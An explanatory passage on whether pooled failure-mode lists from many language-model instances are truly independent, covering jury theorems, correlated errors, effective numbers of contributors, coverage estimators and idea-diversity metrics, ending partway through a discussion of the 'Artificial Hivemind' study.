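# Independence and homogeneity when many language-model instances list failure modes

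## What independence means when models list failure modes

Hazard identification is the stage of a safety review when people list the ways a system could malfunction or cause harm. Each entry is a failure mode, which some fields call a hazard or a risk. Reviewers now often ask a language model for a first list. Because models are cheap to run, reviewers can ask one model many times, or ask several different models, and pool the answers. Pooling adds more when the answers contain different failure modes than when they repeat and omit the same ones.

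Suppose a team is about to release a companion chatbot for emotional support. In twenty separate sessions, the team asks a model how the product could harm its users, and each session produces a list of ten items. Nearly all the lists mention leaked private conversations and bad advice in a crisis. Several mention users who come to rely on the chatbot and drift away from their friends. One mentions what happens to a lonely user when the company shuts the service down. After merging the lists and removing repeats, the team has thirty-five entries. "Independent" has several meanings, and the twenty sessions are certain to meet only one of them, so the merged list may not be equivalent to the work of twenty independent contributors.

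### How a model produces a list

A language model is a mathematical function that takes in a text and gives a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. The software that runs the model picks one fragment at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the step until the answer is complete. The finished answer is a sample from the model's probability distribution over all the answers it could give. An instance is a separate session of the model that has no access to the other sessions. Twenty instances given the same question produce twenty samples from a single distribution, because they all use the same weights, the billions of stored numbers that determine the model's probabilities.

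The temperature setting controls how strongly the random choice favours the likely fragments. Near zero, the software almost always takes the most probable fragment, so the twenty lists come out nearly the same. A higher temperature gives less probable fragments a better chance, but it only reshapes probabilities the model already has and adds no knowledge. A persona prompt, which tells the model to answer as a described person or role, shifts the probabilities by changing the question. In *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks*, Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia (2026) had instances answer as people with a stake in a companion chatbot, including developers, end users and regulators.

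Developers train a model in two broad stages. Pre-training sets the weights so that the model predicts a huge collection of text. Post-training adjusts the weights, using example answers and ratings of the model's own answers, so that the model follows instructions and gives replies that people prefer. Post-training changes which answers are probable, so it also affects how much twenty samples differ.

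### Three meanings of "independent"

In everyday use, independence means that no contributor influenced another. Human groups need secret ballots or written answers before discussion to achieve this, because people defer to whoever speaks first. Model instances in separate sessions are automatically independent in this sense, because no instance reads another's list.

Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Independent Opinions?*, call this causal independence and distinguish it from probabilistic independence, which means that one person's opinion gives no information about another's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) warns against inferring probabilistic independence from causal independence. Voters who never speak to each other can still make the same mistake because they saw the same misleading evidence, learned the same concepts or sat in the same hot room.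 In an example from Dietrich and Spiekermann, sunny weather makes every juror more lenient, so one juror's "innocent" raises the probability that the next juror also says "innocent". Instances of one model have far more in common than jurors do, because they share weights, training text and, in the chatbot team's case, the exact wording of the question.

A second meaning of independence is uncorrelated errors, which means that contributors do not tend to be wrong on the same items and in the same direction. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested for this with Fermi problems, which ask for a rough estimate of a quantity that nobody can look up. They collected 2.51 million answers from 15 open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They split each answer's error into a part shared by all of that model's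 answers to the question and a part specific to that answer.

As expected for isolated instances, the remainders for two instances working on the same question were practically uncorrelated, at between −0.010 and +0.032 depending on the model. Across the whole set of questions, however, the total errors of two answers from the same model correlated at 0.906. Both figures can hold at once. If the true value of a quantity is one million and a model's answers centre on thirty million, one instance might answer twenty million and another forty-five million. The first answer is an excellent guide to the second for someone who doesn't know where the model's answers centre, but no help to someone who does, and both answers are badly wrong. Dietrich and Spiekermann distinguish several versions of probabilistic independence according to what is held fixed, and isolated samples satisfy the version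 that holds every common cause fixed. That isn't enough for a team that wants the right answer, because the common cause is the source of the mistake.

Averaging thirty answers reduced the error of a single answer by a median of 1.7%. The reduction would have been 74–79% if each model's answers had scattered evenly around the truth on every question. Raising the temperature did not help much either. When Fortuna and Bertalanič raised it from 0.4 to 1.0 in four of the models, the spread of the answers grew more than fourfold, but the error of ten pooled answers changed by about 1% at most. The models were small or medium-sized, with 3 to 72 billion weights, and answered without extended reasoning, so the balance between shared error and scatter may be different in the strongest current models.

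A list of failure modes has no single true value to measure errors against, so a third meaning of independence matters here, which is that the lists contain different failure modes. Coverage is the share of the real or known failure modes that the pooled list contains, and a shared omission is a failure mode that no contributor lists. Isolation does little to prevent shared omissions. If a failure mode has a 1% chance of appearing in any single list, it has about an 18% chance of appearing in at least one of twenty. If the model practically never produces it in answer to that question, twenty more sessions will not add it to the pooled list.

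Coverage usually grows when a second contributor joins, but this is weak evidence of independence, because any two imperfect reviewers who are not identical will catch more together than either does alone. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) describes reviewers that looked for 150 known errors. One model's review caught 56 and another model's caught 64, with 35 in common. Together they caught 85, while two reviews by the same model caught only 64. If the two models' catches had been unrelated, they would have shared about 24 errors and caught about 96 in total. The models therefore complemented each other, but their catches overlapped more than chance would produce.

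Deliberately making the instances dependent can even improve coverage. If a coordinator tells one instance to consider only privacy, another only self-harm and a third only what happens when the service fails, their lists will overlap less than independently written lists would.

### Pooling by union and pooling by averaging

Averaging and voting combine many contributions into one answer. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (Douven, 2026) explains that they work because contributors' errors are partly independent and cancel, while the information they share survives. Douven therefore takes useful diversity to mean weakly correlated errors rather than widely spread estimates. If a group's estimates differ widely but all lie above the true value, their average will still be too high.

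A union keeps every distinct item that anyone listed. Bad items don't cancel out and stay in until somebody removes them, but a good item needs only one contributor. The single instance that thought of the chatbot's shutdown puts that failure mode on the team's list, whereas a rule that kept only the items on most lists would delete it. Voting on answers can likewise discard a right answer that few models gave. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026), a study of legal document understanding, found that a vote among three repeats of the same call changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point in either direction, partly because voting corrected some wrong answers and overruled some isolated right ones.

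The difference is larger when the task is to find defects. In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) had panels of models search long chains of reasoning for faulty steps, and compared the results with human annotations. When only the steps flagged by a majority of the panel counted, 86–93% of the flags were right, but the panels found only 38–63% of the faulty steps, because the models seldom flagged exactly the same step. Counting every step that any model flagged (the union) kept most of the gain from having several judges. A procedure in which the models discussed their findings did better than the union in four of six panels and worse in two.

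*Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) reports a similar result for a system that writes answers to cardiology questions and checks them against official guidelines. A single run flagged 36–41% of the errors that a human audit later confirmed, and three runs together flagged 71–80%. More than half of the errors caught came up in only one of the three runs, so a majority vote would have discarded them. The comparison overstates how much repeating the search adds, because each run also wrote new answers, and an error that one run "missed" may never have occurred in it. Only 45–51% of the flagged statements were real errors, so keeping every flag also means keeping many false ones.

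A union is therefore worth having only if someone can sort the good entries from the bad afterwards. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on 305 multiple-choice questions. The majority vote was right on 84.3% of them and the best single model on 90.5%, while at least one model was right on 98.4%. Chance alone could produce that last figure, so it isn't evidence of knowledge that voting misses. Each question had four options, and 15 random guesses would include the right answer about 98.7% of the time. A pool that contains every option is useless for answering a multiple-choice question. A pooled list of hazards can still be useful, because a reviewer who reads "users lose their only confidant when the service closes" can usually judge whether it is a real concern, even if they would never have thought of it.

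Counting votes still helps with that sorting. In *Ensembling LLMs for AI-Augmented Cybersecurity Software Requirements Generation* (2026), repeated runs agreed more on valid requirements than on invented ones, so the number of lists that contain an item is a clue to its quality. The chatbot team could read the frequent items first and then the rare ones.

### Which conditions for a wise crowd apply to a brainstorm

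The "wisdom of crowds" is the finding that a group's pooled judgement is often better than its average member's, and sometimes better than its best member's. The standard example is a contest at an English fair, analysed by the scientist Francis Galton, in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their average was within a pound of the true weight, 1,198 pounds. The journalist James Surowiecki, whose 2004 book popularized the phrase, gave three conditions for a wise crowd. Its members must be diverse, independent of one another, and decentralized, so that each draws on their own knowledge. The group also needs some way to combine that knowledge.

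In *Mobbed up*, a review of the book, Sunstein (2004) accepts that a crowd of nearly identical people will know little more than any one of them, but objects that the three conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient. He thinks the members' knowledge of the question matters most. An average also needs errors that aren't systematically biased in one direction. For majority votes between two options, he cites Condorcet's jury theorem. If the voters are independent and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority's chance of being right approaches certainty as the group grows. If each is more likely than not to be wrong, that chance approaches zero.

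A brainstorm that merges every contributor's list does not need Condorcet's competence condition. A contributor that would think of a given failure mode only one time in ten is still useful, even though it would be a poor voter on that failure mode. Contributors can also be biased, as long as their biases do not all make them miss the same failure modes. Isolating instances helps, since an instance that reads an earlier list may simply extend it, but dividing the topics among them in advance can work as well.

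Diversity is essential to a brainstorm, but it has to be relevant to the task. Sunstein remarks that NASA would not have made better decisions by including members of the Flat Earth Society, and a persona prompt that changes only the tone of a list is no more help to the chatbot team. Decentralization is the condition that twenty identical sessions most plainly lack. People bring knowledge from their own jobs and memories to a meeting, but instances with the same weights and prompt have no private information unless the team gives each one something different to work from, such as a separate set of user complaints.

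### Why omissions cost more than duplicates

Duplicates do limited harm, and the team can see them. Someone spends an hour merging "privacy breach" with "leak of chat logs", and the repeats take up space on the lists. If eight of the ten items on every list are the same, each instance has only two places left for anything else.

Zhou and colleagues note that all later analysis depends on the initial pool of risks. After the brainstorm, the team rates each entry for likelihood and severity, chooses safeguards and writes tests. A later reviewer can question a rating that is too low, but if nobody listed a failure mode, there is no rating to question and no test that might expose it.

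When twenty lists agree closely, the product may have few ways to fail, or the model may have a blind spot that every instance shares. The agreement looks the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the team needs a source outside the pool, such as records of past incidents, a different method of analysis or people who know the product's users.

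## Probability theory for pooled estimates and pooled lists

Probability theory gives ways to calculate what shared errors cost a vote or an average, and what shared omissions cost a merged list.

### Majority votes and the questions most voters get wrong

Condorcet's jury theorem describes an odd number N of voters choosing between a right answer and a wrong one. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. The majority's chance of being right is then the same as the chance of getting more heads than tails in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p. If p is 0.6, the majority is right about 73% of the time with nine voters and about 98% of the time with 101. If p is 0.4, the majority is wrong at those same rates.

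The independence condition fails when some questions are harder than others for everyone. One voter's mistake is then a sign that the question is hard, which raises the probability that the next voter is wrong too. Suppose that each voter has a 90% chance of answering correctly on the 90% of questions that are easy, and a 40% chance on the 10% that are misleading. A single voter is right on 85% of the whole set. Condorcet's formula with p = 0.85 predicts that a majority of seven voters will be right on 98.8%, but the correct figure is 92.7%. Adding more voters lowers the accuracy toward 90%, because the majority of a very large group is almost always right on the easy questions and almost always wrong on the misleading ones.

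Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the general case for NASA, which was interested in flight software that runs several separately written programs and acts on the majority's output. They let the proportion of programs that fail vary between inputs. As the number of programs grows, the system's failure rate approaches the share of inputs on which more than half of all such programs would fail, plus half the share on which exactly half would. They had no data on how this proportion varies in practice, so they tried several invented patterns. In one, five programs cut the failure rate about a hundredfold, whereas independent failures would have meant a cut of more than a hundred-thousandfold. In another, seven programs did better than any larger number.

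### Averages and the value of disagreement

For numerical estimates, an exact identity describes what averaging gains. Krogh and Vedelsby, in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning*, derived it for groups of neural networks, but it holds for estimates from any source:

squared error of the average = average squared error of the members − average squared distance of the members from their average

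The last term measures disagreement. The proof starts from the fact that each member's error is the group's error plus that member's distance from the group average. If we square these sums and average them over the members, the cross terms cancel because distances from an average add up to zero.

Suppose the chatbot will receive 100 complaints next month, and three contributors predict 110, 130 and 150. Their average is 130, which is 30 too high, so its squared error is 900. This equals the contributors' average squared error, 1,167, minus their disagreement (the variance of their predictions), 267. If the third contributor had predicted 50 instead of 150, each individual error would be as large as before, but the disagreement would be 1,156. The average would then be about 97, with a squared error of only 11.

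Disagreement is never negative, so the group's squared error is never larger than the members' average squared error, although the best member may still beat the group. Krogh and Vedelsby point out that a team can measure disagreement without knowing the right answers. If disagreement is high, the members' errors must be large on average, but low disagreement doesn't show that their errors are small, because members with the same bias can agree closely and all be wrong.

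More disagreement helps only if the members' own errors grow by less than the disagreement does. Raising the temperature did little in Fortuna and Bertalanič's experiment with Fermi problems, so the individual answers must have become worse by nearly as much as the disagreement grew. A contributor with different errors is more useful than extra randomness. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) looked for the best way to divide five forecasts among five models. The model whose removal worsened the team's forecasts most was the third most accurate on its own.

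### The effective number of independent contributors

A formula from survey statistics, due to Leslie Kish, converts a correlated group into an equivalent number of independent contributors. Suppose k estimates all have the same error variance, and the errors of every pair correlate at r. The variance of their average is the variance of one estimate multiplied by (1 + (k − 1)r)/k. For n independent estimates the multiplier is 1/n. Setting the two equal gives the effective number:

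n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If r is zero, every contributor counts in full. If r is positive, n_eff can never exceed 1/r, however many contributors join.

| Correlation r | 5 contributors | 20 contributors | 100 contributors | Ceiling (1/r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) applied the formula to nine models that classified pairs of sentences. Their errors correlated at 0.391 on average, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise that number above about 2.6. The formula assumes that all pairs of judges are equally correlated, which is not true of real panels, but a second calculation without that assumption gave 2.16.

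The choice of correlation matters more than the choice of formula. For instances of the same model, the near-zero correlation that Fortuna and Bertalanič found within a single question would make thirty instances count as thirty independent contributors, while their figure of 0.906 across all questions would make them count as 1.1. The correlation across questions is the right one for estimating how close the average will come to the truth.

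Decision analysts had studied the same problem with human experts. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how much a decision-maker can learn from sources whose errors follow a joint normal distribution. They showed that a set of dependent sources is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones, and that the upper limits on precision "tend to be remarkably low". The value of each further source can also fall quickly. Kish's formula gives the equivalent number of independent sources when all the experts are equally reliable and equally correlated and the decision-maker has no other information. *Why Are Experts Correlated?* concludes that consulting many experts often isn't worthwhile, though it notes that experts agree much more in some fields than in others.

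### How a merged list grows

A merged list follows different arithmetic, because a failure mode needs only one contributor to get onto it. Let pᵢ be the probability that failure mode i appears in a single list. The probability that n separate lists all omit it is (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ, so the probability that at least one list contains it is 1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ. Adding this up over all failure modes gives the expected length of the merged list:

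expected number found = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]

Suppose the chatbot has forty real failure modes, in four groups of ten. The first ten are obvious, like leaked conversations, and each has an 80% chance of appearing in any one list. The chance is 20% for each of the second ten and 2% for each of the third ten. The model never produces the last ten in answer to the team's question.

| Chance of appearing in one list | Found by 1 list | Found by 10 lists | Found by 100 lists | Most that any number can find |
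|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (ten failure modes) | 8.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.2 (ten) | 2.0 | 8.9 | 10.0 | 10 |
| 0.02 (ten) | 0.2 | 1.8 | 8.7 | 10 |
| 0 (ten) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All forty, before rounding | 10.2 | 20.8 | 28.7 | 30 |

Ten pooled lists contain about twice as many different failure modes as one list. Ninety more lists add about eight, nearly all from the group with a 2% chance of appearing in any one list. Coverage never exceeds 75%, however many lists are pooled.

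If ten other contributors write lists of the same average length, but no failure mode is harder than the others for the group as a whole, each failure mode has a 25.5% chance of appearing in each list. Ten lists then find 37.9 of the forty on average. This holds even if each contributor has strengths and complete blind spots, as long as one contributor's blind spots are unrelated to the others'. Both sets of ten lists contain the same number of entries on average before merging, so the difference of about seventeen failure modes comes entirely from the model instances' shared pattern of difficulty.

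The effective number of contributors is a poor guide to how much a merged list gains from additional lists. If an omission counts as an error, two of the model's lists correlate at about 0.55 across the forty failure modes. By Kish's formula, ten lists are then equivalent to 1.7 independent contributors, and no number of lists is equivalent to more than 1.8. These figures are accurate for an average, but they wrongly suggest that lists after the second or third add nothing to the merged list, which keeps growing well past the tenth.

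Two models can also have nearly the same effective number but very different merged lists. For example, with forty possible failure modes, one model might give fifteen of them a 68% chance each and never mention the rest, while another always mentions the same six and gives each of the other thirty-four a chance of about 12%. Both produce 10.2 items per list on average, and by Kish's formula ten lists from either model are equivalent to about 1.7 independent contributors. Merging ten lists yields fifteen failure modes from the first model and about thirty-one from the second. Further lists add nothing for the first model but eventually include all forty for the second. The formula uses only the average correlation between pairs of lists, whereas the growth of a long merged list depends on whether the rarely mentioned items have a small chance of appearing or no chance at all.

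### Why separate work still produces shared omissions

The forty-item example has the same mathematical structure as Eckhardt and Lee's model of software. An input to the programs corresponds to a failure mode, and a program's failure on that input corresponds to a list's omission. Let q be the probability that a randomly chosen program fails on a particular input. Two programs whose authors never communicated both fail on that input with probability q². Over all inputs, therefore:

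chance that both fail = (average of q)² + variance of q

The independence assumption leaves out the variance of q, which is zero only when q is the same for practically every input. Eckhardt and Lee therefore concluded that separately written programs fail independently only if all inputs are equally hard. They compared this to tossing two similar coins whose chance of tails is 0.4 under one condition and 0.6 under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%. The excess comes entirely from the shared condition, since neither coin influences the other.

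The excess can be far larger than that. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example with five kinds of input, of which the most common is easy and the other four are hard to varying degrees. A single program fails 0.58% of the time. Two programs would both fail 0.003% of the time if their failures were independent, but in the example they both fail 0.37% of the time, so adding the second program removes only about a third of the failures. Earlier experiments had similar results. In the most famous, by Knight and Leveson, 27 separately written programs failed together far more often than independence would predict.

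In the chatbot example, a single list omits a randomly chosen failure mode with probability 0.745. Two lists from the model both omit it with probability 0.66, compared with 0.555 for two unrelated lists. The second list therefore adds 3.4 new failure modes on average, instead of the 7.6 that an unrelated list would add. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) proved the corresponding result for finding faults in a program in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*. Repeating one search method does worse than independence predicts unless every fault is equally hard for it to find.

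### How different methods can beat independence

*Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) extended the model to programs written by deliberately different methods. Each method has its own pattern of difficulty, so the chance that two programs written by different methods both fail is the product of their average failure rates plus the covariance of the two patterns. Covariance measures whether the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be hard for the other. It can be negative, in which case the two programs fail together less often than independent programs would.

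Suppose the chatbot team finds a second way of questioning the model that reverses the pattern in the table. The ten failure modes that never appeared now have an 80% chance each, the ten rare ones have 20%, the ten moderately common ones have 2%, and the ten obvious ones never appear. Each list from the second method also contains 10.2 items on average. One list from each method finds 20.3 failure modes, compared with 13.6 for two lists from the same method and 17.8 for two unrelated lists. That is almost as many as ten lists from the original method find. Five lists from each method find about 34, because lists from the same method still overlap.

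Such a perfect reversal is unrealistic, but an experiment on railway signalling software came partway towards it. The psychologists who ran it trained one group of students to check code by reading it and another group to test it by running it. Littlewood and colleagues analysed the results for 27 checkers and 36 testers, who searched two simulated programs with eight deliberately placed faults in each. In the second program, one fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the checkers, while another escaped 81% of the checkers and 28% of the testers. From these rates they calculated the average share of faults that each pair of people would leave:

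| Pair | First program | Second program |
|---|---|---|
| Two checkers | 23.5% | 25.3% |
| Two testers | 28.2% | 32.9% |
| One checker and one tester | 19.9% | 17.9% |
| One of each, if their omissions were unrelated | 19.4% | 21.7% |

The mixed pair did better than it would have under independence only in the second program, but it had the best result in both programs, even though testers were less effective than checkers. Method diversity can therefore help when the two patterns of difficulty are unrelated or even somewhat similar.

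The theory also implies that if several methods are equally good by themselves, and repeating any of them is equally useful, it is best to use all of them and spread the effort as evenly as possible. With five searches and three methods, for example, a split of two, two and one beats three, one and one. But if one method finds very little, pairing it with a better method can be worse than using the better method twice, no matter how different their omissions are. Littlewood and colleagues add in their 2001 review that nobody could justify assuming a negative correlation in a real software project without measuring it. A team that varies its prompts or models can't justify assuming one without measurement either.

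The rule applies when one success is enough, as it is for a merged list, but it does not extend to majority voting. Littlewood and colleagues note that when two of three programs must be right, a mixture of equally reliable methods can do worse than three programs written by one method. If only one method handles a certain kind of input well, the other two programs can outvote the one written by that method.

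### Estimating what is still missing

Nobody knows the values of pᵢ for a real product, so a team has to use the lists it already has to estimate how many failure modes are missing. Statisticians have developed several ways to do this based on how often items recur, and ecologists use them to estimate how many species live in an area when no survey has recorded them all. Few items are likely to be missing if most appear on many lists, while a large number of items that appear only once suggests that more remain.

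Good–Turing estimation, which the statistician I. J. Good developed from an idea of Alan Turing's, predicts how many new items the next list will add. For each of its n lists, the team counts the items that appear on no other list, which are the items that list would have added if it had arrived last. The average of these counts is f₁/n, where f₁ is the number of items that appear on exactly one list. In the forty-item example, ten lists contain about 4.4 such items, so the estimate for the eleventh list is 0.44 new items. The true expectation is 0.38. Good–Turing is therefore useful for the narrow question of whether to run the same prompt on the same model again.

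The statistician Anne Chao's estimator goes further and gives a minimum for the number of items that have not yet appeared. It also uses f₂, the number of items on exactly two lists:

missing items ≥ ((n − 1)/n) × f₁² / (2f₂)

The formula would be about right if every item had the same chance of appearing. When the chances differ, the missing items are mostly rarer than those that appeared once or twice, so the formula underestimates how many are missing. In the example, f₂ is about 3.2 after ten lists, and the formula gives about 2.7 missing items. The team would conclude that there are at least 23 or 24 failure modes in total. The model could still produce nine more, and there are another ten that it cannot produce.

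Capture–recapture estimates a total from only two lists. A biologist catches and marks some fish, releases them, and later makes a second catch. If half the fish in the second catch carry marks, the first catch was probably about half the population. The estimated total is therefore the size of the first catch times the size of the second, divided by the number of fish in both. This assumes that a fish's chance of being in the second catch is the same whether or not it was in the first. Two lists from the chatbot model violate that assumption. They contain 10.2 items each and share 6.8, so the formula gives a total of about 15 when the real total is 40. The estimate is too low because both lists favour the same obvious failure modes, which increases the overlap, and the formula gives a smaller total when the overlap is larger.

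Capture–recapture would also underestimate the total in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, where the true number of errors is known to be 150. The two models caught 56 and 64 errors, with 35 in common, so the estimate would be 102, about a third too few. For the two reviews by the same model, the estimate would be only about 65 if each review caught about 56.

Lists from methods with opposite strengths produce the reverse error. In the example with the reversed pattern, a list from each method would usually share no items, and the formula would then give no finite estimate. With a single shared item, it would give a total of about 100. A small overlap between lists from different methods can therefore mean that many failure modes remain to be found, or only that the methods tend to find different ones.

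More lists from the same model correct the errors that come from rare items, but not those that come from items the model has zero probability of listing. After a hundred lists in the forty-item example, the merged list contains 28.7 failure modes, and Chao's formula estimates that 1.3 are missing. The total of 30 equals the number of failure modes the model can produce, which is ten fewer than the product has. The lists would look the same whether the product had none, ten or a thousand failure modes that the model never lists, so the team cannot calculate that number from the lists alone.

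## How researchers measure whether generated ideas are the same

Good–Turing estimation, Chao's formula and capture–recapture all start from counts of how often items recur, so someone must first decide which entries are the same item. If the team doesn't notice that "privacy breach" on one list and "leak of chat logs" on another are the same failure mode, one item with two appearances becomes two items with one appearance each. In the forty-item example, that one mistake would raise Chao's estimate of the missing items after ten lists from 2.7 to 8.4.

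A person can merge a few lists by hand, but a hundred lists of ten items contain 1,000 entries and 499,500 pairs to compare, so researchers usually automate the comparison.

### Embedding similarity and duplicate thresholds

An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a fixed-length list of numbers, and its developers train it so that texts with related meanings get similar numbers. One widely used model, OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, produces 1,536 numbers for each text. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two such lists, a and b:

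cosine similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Cosine similarity multiplies the matching numbers in two embeddings, adds the results, and divides the sum by the product of the embeddings' lengths when drawn as arrows. For example, the embeddings (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a similarity of 24/25, or 0.96. Identical texts score 1 and unrelated texts score close to 0. To find duplicates, researchers choose a threshold, often 0.7 or 0.8, and treat every pair above it as the same idea.

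Embeddings reflect wording as well as meaning, so they can score two different ideas as more similar than two nearly identical ones. *A Cognitive Framework for Idea Diversity in Large Language Models* (Deng, Brucks and Toubia, 2026) gives examples from an experiment on fitness products. One person suggested "eating more fruits and vegetables daily to strengthen the body", and another suggested eating plenty of fruit every day, "especially apples, oranges, bananas, and cherries". These nearly identical ideas have a similarity of only 0.37. A model's ideas for a smart kettlebell and a smart jump rope score 0.71, mainly because both descriptions mention sensors, tracking and a companion app. Any similarity threshold low enough to merge the fruit ideas would also merge the kettlebell with the jump rope.

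These errors distort comparisons between people and models. People phrase the same idea in many ways, which makes their ideas look more varied than they are, while a model's uniform style makes its different ideas look alike. Deng and colleagues found that the diversity gap between people and a model was two to three times as large with one embedding measure as with measures based on categories of meaning. Both kinds of measure still ranked the groups in the same order.

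### Scores for a whole set of ideas

The most common summary of a set is the average similarity of all its pairs, or the average distance, which is one minus the similarity. Either average becomes less informative as the number of distinct ideas grows. If a set contains two equally common and completely unrelated ideas, two entries drawn at random differ half the time. With four such ideas they differ 75% of the time, with twenty 95%, and with forty 97.5%, so doubling the number of ideas from twenty to forty barely changes the average.

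Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, proposed a measure that doubles when the number of equally common, unrelated ideas doubles. The calculation starts with a square table of the similarities between all n texts, with ones on the diagonal. After dividing every entry by n, the researcher calculates the table's eigenvalues, λ₁ to λₙ, which add up to one and show how the set's variation divides among separate directions. Then:

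Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score is 1 if all the texts are identical and n if every pair has a similarity of zero. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The kettlebell and the jump rope therefore count as 1.51 ideas, though a careful reader would count two, and the two fruit suggestions count as 1.86, though a careful reader would count one. The formula works with any suitable measure of similarity, but it doesn't correct errors in that measure.

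In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 such scores. They distinguish three components of diversity. Variety is the number of categories in a set, balance is how evenly the entries are spread among them, and disparity is how different the categories are from one another. They built series of 10,000-sentence sets from Wikipedia in which one component increased while the other two stayed fixed, then checked whether each score put the sets in the right order. They advise against using average pairwise distance, which did worse than several alternatives on all three components.

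None of the scores responded to one component alone, so a higher score may mean that a set contains more ideas (variety), spreads its entries more evenly, or has ideas that lie further apart. Variety is the component that matters for a merged list of failure modes. To measure it, Su and colleagues recommend either the average distance from each text to its nearest neighbour or the total length of the shortest network that connects all the texts. Results also changed with the embedding model. Average pairwise distance tracked variety poorly with two of the models and reasonably well with a third. The tests used single encyclopedia sentences in very large sets, so the rankings may not hold for a few hundred hazard descriptions.

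### Coding by meaning and the effective number of ideas

In coding by meaning, a person or a language model assigns each entry to a category according to its content, without using embeddings. For the fitness products, Deng and colleagues used a model to propose categories and then revised them by hand. Their final scheme has nine industry contexts, nine psychological needs and ten product forms. Each idea gets one label from each group, so there are 810 possible combinations.

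The chatbot team could code its entries in the same way, using the source of each harm and its effect on the user:

| Entry | Source | Effect on the user |
|---|---|---|
| Hackers publish private conversations | Outsider | Lost privacy |
| A data breach exposes chat logs | Outsider | Lost privacy |
| An employee reads a user's chats | Staff | Lost privacy |
| The service closes and a user loses their only confidant | Company decision | Lost support |

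The first two entries have the same labels, so the four entries contain three distinct combinations. The effective number of ideas also takes into account how common each one is. It comes from ecology, where it gives the effective number of species in a population, and it is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares pᵢ:

effective number of ideas = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here the shares are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, which gives 2.83. If all three combinations were equally common, the result would be 3. The Vendi score gives the same number when similarity is 1 within a category and 0 between categories. Kish's formula for the effective number of contributors is instead based on correlated errors.

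The number of distinct ideas depends on how fine the categories are. If the team coded only the effect on the user, the first three entries would merge, leaving two distinct ideas and an effective number of 1.75. Whether to group the employee with the hackers depends on how the team will use the list. Encryption and penetration tests address hackers, while access rules and audit logs address staff, so a team choosing safeguards should put them in separate categories.

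The effective number also gives little weight to rare ideas. If seven of ten entries describe the same failure mode and the other three each describe a different one, the set has four distinct failure modes and an effective number of 2.56. If the ten entries describe only three failure modes, split four, three and three, the effective number is higher, at 2.97. The first set is better for a merged list, so the team should also report the plain count of distinct failure modes.

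### Automatic readers

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) counts two answers as different only if someone who has seen one would probably benefit from seeing the other. Two stories with the same plot and different character names therefore count as the same. The researchers labelled 1,100 pairs of answers by this rule, because standard measures of word overlap did not match human judgement. They trained a classifier on 1,000 of the pairs, and it agreed with the human labels on 79 of the remaining 100.

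One benchmark counts distinct answers by comparing each new answer with one random member of every existing group and adding it to the first group that a classifier judges equivalent. This works for the benchmark's sets of ten answers, but in a long list even a small error rate can hide many new items. If the classifier wrongly matches 2% of different pairs and its errors are independent, a new failure mode compared with 34 existing entries has only about a 50% chance of being counted as new.

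Large language models can judge the novelty of ideas better than embedding measures can. *Can LLM Agents Discover?* (2026) tested seven automatic measures of the novelty of machine-learning engineering ideas against human annotations. GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.732 with the human scores, higher than any embedding measure, while a smaller model did about as well as embeddings. To save effort, the study suggests searching quickly for similar candidates and then having a model judge each one. The search would need a low similarity cut-off to find pairs like the two fruit suggestions.

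Human judgments are also an imperfect standard. In *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), human annotators agreed with each other on 91.6% of labels overall, and a language model agreed with the combined human labels on 89.9%. But the annotators agreed substantially less on labels about diversity than on those about quality.

### The "Artificial Hivemind" and its reanalysis

*Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest studies of repetition, uses embedding similarity as its main evidence. The researchers sampled 50 answers from each of more than 70 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. The average similarity between one model's answers to the same prompt was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the averages ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. In a pool of 25 models, the 50 most similar answers to each prompt came from about eight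 models on average. The researchers concluded that models repeat themselves and also resemble one another.

Their best-known example is a request for a metaphor about time. Twenty-five models gave 1,250 answers, which the original text described as forming two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver".

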